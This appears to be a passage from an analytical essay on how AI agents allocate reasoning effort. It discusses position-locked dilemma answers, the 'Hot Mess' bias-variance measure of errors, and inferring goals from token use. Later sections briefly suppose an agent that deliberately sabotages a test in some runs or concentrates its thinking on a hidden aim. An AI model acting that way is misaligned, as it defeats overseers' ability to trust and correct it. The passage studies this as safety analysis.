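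*When Counterbalancing Hides the Bias* (Won, Jang and Kim, 2026) reports a July 2026 test of Claude Opus 5 on 18 dilemmas with no right answer, such as loyalty against fairness. The model answered each dilemma 40 times at each of five effort levels, with the labels A and B swapped for half of the answers. The paper calls a dilemma position-locked if the model's usual letter stays the same after the swap, which suggests that the model is choosing a letter rather than an option. The model never reasoned before answering at the two lowest effort levels, and did so 21.8% of the time at the highest. At most one dilemma was position-locked at any level.

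More effort therefore left position-driven choices unchanged, but there were almost none to remove. The test also covers only one model and English prompts. In a separate test with Korean prompts and thinking explicitly switched on, the same model reasoned 68.3% of the time, so effort level alone is a poor predictor of whether it will think.

Other models in the study had far more position-locked dilemmas. Claude Opus 4.8 was locked on 61% of them in Anthropic's subscription program, 39% when the researchers called it directly, and 22% with reasoning enabled. Reasoning was off in the first two conditions, so it cannot explain the drop from 61% to 39%. That drop is therefore better evidence of the harness's influence.

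### Consistent errors and random ones

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, asked whether models' errors become more consistent as they think for longer. They usually took at least 30 samples of a model's answer to each question and divided the error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance.

Bias measures how far the model's average answer is from the right one, and variance measures how much its answers differ from one another. The study's main measure, error-incoherence, is the total variance across questions divided by the total error. It is 0 if a model always makes the same mistakes and approaches 1 if its average answers are nearly right but individual answers vary.

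In the software tasks, each test passes or fails. If an agent passes a test with probability q, the error is 1 − q, the squared bias is (1 − q)² and the variance is q(1 − q). The variance share for that test is therefore q. Across tests of equal weight, the measure is the chance that an agent would pass a randomly chosen failed test if it started again.

Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 models on science questions, software repairs and questions about AI safety. The variance share was higher on questions that led to longer reasoning. To allow for difficulty, they split each question's answers at the median length and found that the longer half had a higher variance share but similar accuracy. When they gave the models larger reasoning budgets, the variance share fell slightly for every model except Sonnet 4.

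These findings are compatible if unusually long reasoning is often a sign that an attempt is going badly, while a larger budget gives the model more chance to correct itself. A run that has lasted longer than usual for its task is a warning that its outcome is hard to predict.

The cause may lie partly in the questions. *another short critique of the anthropic hot mess paper* points out that a short argument may support only one or two of a question's possible answers, while long arguments could support more. Longer reasoning would then go with more varied answers for any model. *the hot mess paper conflates three distinct failure modes* adds that the variance combines at least three kinds of failure with different causes and remedies.

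### What habits hide about goals

If an agent spends computation optimally, its spending reveals something about its goals. In the worked example, the best number of tokens is 2000 × ln(45V), so an observer who knows the price and the success curve can calculate

V = e^(t/2000) / 45.

An agent that uses 10,000 tokens would appear to value success at $3.30, and one that uses 15,000 at $40. If habit determines the number of tokens, neither figure measures how much the agent values success. Because the formula is exponential, the second agent's habit of using 50% more tokens would make it appear to value success about 12 times as much.

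It is just as hard to tell why an agent neglects something. Suppose an agent takes a ten-question exam and never reaches the last question, which is worth the most points. It may not value those points, or it may answer the questions in order and run out of tokens, as many models do. Moving the last question to the front would help separate the two explanations. If the agent then answers it, it probably valued the points all along.

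That conclusion still depends on an assumption. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, describe behaviour as the product of a reward function R, which represents the agent's goals, and a planner p, which turns goals into actions. They write this as p(R) = π, where π is what the agent would do in every situation. They prove that for any behaviour and any reward function, some planner produces that behaviour from that reward function. The proof is short, because a planner can ignore its reward function and always produce π. Even a complete record of the agent's behaviour is therefore compatible with every possible goal.

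Armstrong and Mindermann argue that choosing the simplest explanation also fails, because some absurd explanations are about as simple as any. One is that the agent wants to do exactly what it does at each moment. Another reverses both parts of a sensible explanation, so that the agent wants the opposite of what we thought and always plans to defeat its own goals. In the exam, the agent might want to write about whichever question comes first, which fits its behaviour whatever order the questions are in.

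An observer can rule this out only by assuming that the agent's goals concern points, not the order of the questions. Armstrong and Mindermann call such assumptions normative and argue that people rely on shared ones when they judge each other's motives. For an AI system, the observer can use training records as well as behaviour. If the system was rewarded for points regardless of order, a preference for the first question is more likely to be a habit than a goal. But this inference also relies on an assumption about how rewards shape goals.

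The dilemmas show how easily a researcher can mistake a habit for a value. On one of them, Opus 4.8 answered B all 20 times with the labels in one order and all 20 times with them reversed. It therefore chose each option half the time, and a researcher who looked only at the total would have concluded that it was neutral.

### Are habitual agents safer?

An agent that thinks by habit may overlook something important. On exams, models neglected late questions even when they were valuable. An agent might also neglect a safety warning near the end of a long list of instructions, though this is an argument by analogy, not a finding. If an agent did neglect the warning, raising the stated stakes might not help, since stakes had little effect on how models divided their tokens.

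Habitual agents are harder to predict than optimal ones in new situations. An observer who knew an optimal agent's goals and how much computation checking takes could work out roughly when it would check its work, but would have to measure a habitual agent's behaviour first. In familiar settings, habitual agents may be easier to predict, because good records of past behaviour can be easier to obtain than an accurate account of an agent's goals.

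On the other hand, a habitual agent may be less able to concentrate its thinking on a hidden aim. An optimal agent would think hardest when it had a rare chance to advance that aim. An agent that used the same number of tokens whatever the stakes would often miss the chance. This argument is limited, because some harmful acts need little thought, and an agent that habitually thinks for a long time might use enough tokens anyway. Training could also make the harmful behaviour itself a habit.

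Based on their results, Hägele and colleagues expect that failures of advanced systems on complex tasks will look more like industrial accidents than the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. In *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, RobertM replies that the variance share doesn't measure how dangerous the remaining bias is. The formula supports this objection. Suppose an agent passes a test in 99% of runs and deliberately sabotages it in the same way in the rest. The variance share is 99%, even though every failure serves the same purpose.

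Jascha Sohl-Dickstein, who co-wrote the study, argues that measured trends predict future systems better than thought experiments do, and thinks low bias with higher variance is a much better position to be in. A system that rarely fails is preferable to one that fails constantly, but that depends on the total error and the harm each failure does, not on how much of the error comes from variance. A reply to RobertM on the study's behalf accepted that the word "coherence" had caused confusion and that some of the writing overstated the implications for alignment. The study is good evidence that failures on long tasks vary between attempts, but weak evidence about whether a future system would pursue a hidden goal.

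### Good judgement on familiar tasks, habit elsewhere

Agents may well end up between the two extremes. The pressure to cut costs is strongest on large, repetitive uses, so an agent could use computation almost optimally on routine work but treat an unfamiliar task like the familiar one it most resembles.

The loss would then depend on which familiar kind of task the new one resembles. Suppose an agent has learned the best amount of thinking for the easy, medium and hard tasks used earlier, whose success curves have constants of 500, 2,000 and 4,000. Success is worth $1 and tokens cost $10 per million. If a new hard task looks like a medium one, the agent stops at 7,600 tokens instead of 12,500 and loses about 5 cents. If it looks like an easy one, the agent stops at 2,600 tokens and loses about 33 cents. The largest losses in this example come from hard tasks that look easy.

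An observer could use decision theory for some kinds of task and response curves for others, choosing between them by varying the stakes or the price, as in the experiment outlined earlier. If token use changes by about the right amount, decision theory can also predict how it will respond to untried prices and stakes. If not, the observer has to rely on measurements from similar tasks and allow a wide margin of error.

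Such tests could easily make agents look better than they are, because the tasks that are easiest to test on are also the easiest to train on. An agent might adjust its thinking perfectly on public programming problems and still follow a fixed routine in a company's unusual in-house software. The observer should include tasks that differ from the training data in content as well as difficulty.
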